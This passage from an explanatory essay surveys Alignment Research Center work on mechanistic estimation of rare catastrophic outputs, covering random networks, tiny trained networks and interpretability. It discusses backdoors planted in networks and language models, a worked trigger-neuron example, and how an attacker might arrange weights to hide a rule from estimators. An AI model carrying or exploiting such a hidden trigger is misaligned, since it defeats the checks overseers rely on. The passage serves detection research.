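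*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could help with rare catastrophes. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability $10^{-18}$. Finding one such output by running the model would take around $10^{18}$ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million.

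A backdoor can make the independence assumption false. Suppose a trigger appears in one input in a billion and makes all three conditions hold at once. The true probability of catastrophe is then about $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate. Yet the trigger accounts for only a thousandth of the cases where each condition holds, so measuring the conditions separately would not reveal it. The estimate is safe to use only if the search for connections between the conditions would have found this one.

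Neyman and colleagues do not expect people to read the explanations. An explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and an algorithm would use it to compute the estimate. This differs greatly from looking for a short program, because a complete explanation in ARC's sense need not be short enough for anyone to check by eye.

### Rare events in untrained networks

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it comes from a network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic method is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. For a trained network, the method may need advice about the structure that training created.

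The best results so far concern untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes the averages, variances and correlations of the neurons' activity. For more precision, they also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve. Multiplying by the weights changes all of these statistics in a simple way, but the nonlinear functions require approximations.

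In the simplest case, a single neuron receives an input that follows a standard bell curve and replaces negative values with zero. Its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 328,000 weights. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. In theory, its advantage grows with the width of the network, but it works less well on deeper networks. In June, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) opened a public contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, that started with networks of eight hidden layers of the same width.

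The advantage is larger for rare events. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the method sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30 percent, using about as much computation as $N$ samples. With the computation needed for a million samples, it would sometimes be able to estimate the probability of an event that happens once in 100 million inputs. A million random samples would miss such an event 99 percent of the time.

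This is still far from the 85-bit trigger used earlier. Each extra bit halves a trigger's frequency, so a hundredfold improvement covers less than 7 more bits. The networks were also untrained, so they contained no learned rules. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to random logical formulas and other structures that also contain no learned rules.

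### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

Progress on trained networks has been much slower. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. Several were trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these that Hilton discusses has 10 weights, reads two numbers and gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. ARC's explanation predicts this error rate almost exactly and has a total surprise of about 40 bits, which is plausibly as low as possible.

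The largest network in the collection that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has tried and so far failed to understand one with 432 weights. Hilton could work out what several of its neurons compute, such as the largest number seen so far, but could not turn this into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. For this network, even a mechanistic estimate that only matched random sampling would be a major breakthrough.

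In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, another researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes the center's long-term plan. Researchers would record each new piece of structure as the network learns it during training, and use this record to estimate the probability of catastrophe. They would then train the network to lower the estimate. They need to watch the training because obfuscation could make the structure impossible to extract from the finished weights. A customer who receives only the weights could not use this method.

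Winer suspects that the best way to record structure is a form of compression. For example, AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, can be reproduced from the rules, a learning algorithm and a random seed. That description is very short but slow to run, so Winer suggests supplementing it with longer programs that run faster. The idea is still tentative, and Winer says ARC does not fully understand even one nontrivial example. A related project, which would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold.

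The word "mechanistic" also lacks a formal definition. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, hoped to replace it with a measurable test. They conjectured that some mechanistic method always beats sampling by at least a small margin, which researchers could use to search for good methods. In December 2026 they reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and they consider it only a small setback for the overall plan.

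Other groups have moved away from complete explanations. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now prioritizes work that could improve safety within 18 months, partly because safety researchers already need interpretability to investigate misbehavior and to monitor reasoning that models do not write out. Lindsey also writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

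Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Even if this is right, a hidden rule may depend on how neurons work together, and the 432-weight network shows how hard it is to estimate behavior from an understanding of individual neurons. Partial understanding can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026) find in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that examining individual neurons helps auditors discover hidden behaviors in finetuned models.

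### Whether a hidden rule would cause surprise

A hidden rule causes surprise only if the observed behavior includes its effects. Suppose an explanation predicts that a model never misbehaves, but testers find one case of misbehavior among a billion inputs. If the explanation is revised to allow errors at that rate, the exception leaves about 31 bits of surprise. If the tests never include the input that triggers the misbehavior, there is no exception to explain. An explanation of a model's average accuracy can therefore have the lowest possible total surprise and still omit a backdoor.

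Hilton's definition of full understanding offers another possible check. Under this definition, an explanation is complete when its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model. Planting a backdoor takes extra optimization that would not be needed to explain the model's ordinary performance. But the amount of optimization in a trained network is hard to measure, and the size of the weights gives only an upper limit, so the calculation has the same weakness as subtracting $B$ from $L$.

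Mechanistic estimates are more promising because they can start from a question about a specific harmful output. Consider a neuron that compares 85 random input bits with a stored trigger, adding 1 for each match and subtracting 1 for each mismatch. It becomes active only if the total is above 84, which happens for one input in $2^{85}$, a probability of $2.6 \times 10^{-26}$. An estimator that treats the total as a bell curve with the correct average and variance would give a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. This is more than a million times too high, but it shows, without anyone having to guess the trigger, that the neuron can become active.

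A planted rule in a real network would probably be harder to recognize. It may be spread across several layers, and an attacker could arrange the weights so that the usual approximations hide it. The estimator would then have to account for the connections between those weights, and no method reliably finds them in trained networks with even a few hundred weights.

The networks that ARC fully understands are too small to test this using the earlier backdoor estimate. At 32 bits per weight, the 32-weight network takes 1,024 bits, less than the 1,135 bits estimated for one backdoor in a language model. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers take about 266,000 bits and have few enough inputs to check them all. Researchers could add a second layer, so that the network can store an isolated exception, and plant a rule that gives the wrong answer for one list. They could then estimate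 the error rate from the weights, without running the network on that list, and compare the result with estimates for clean networks trained the same way.
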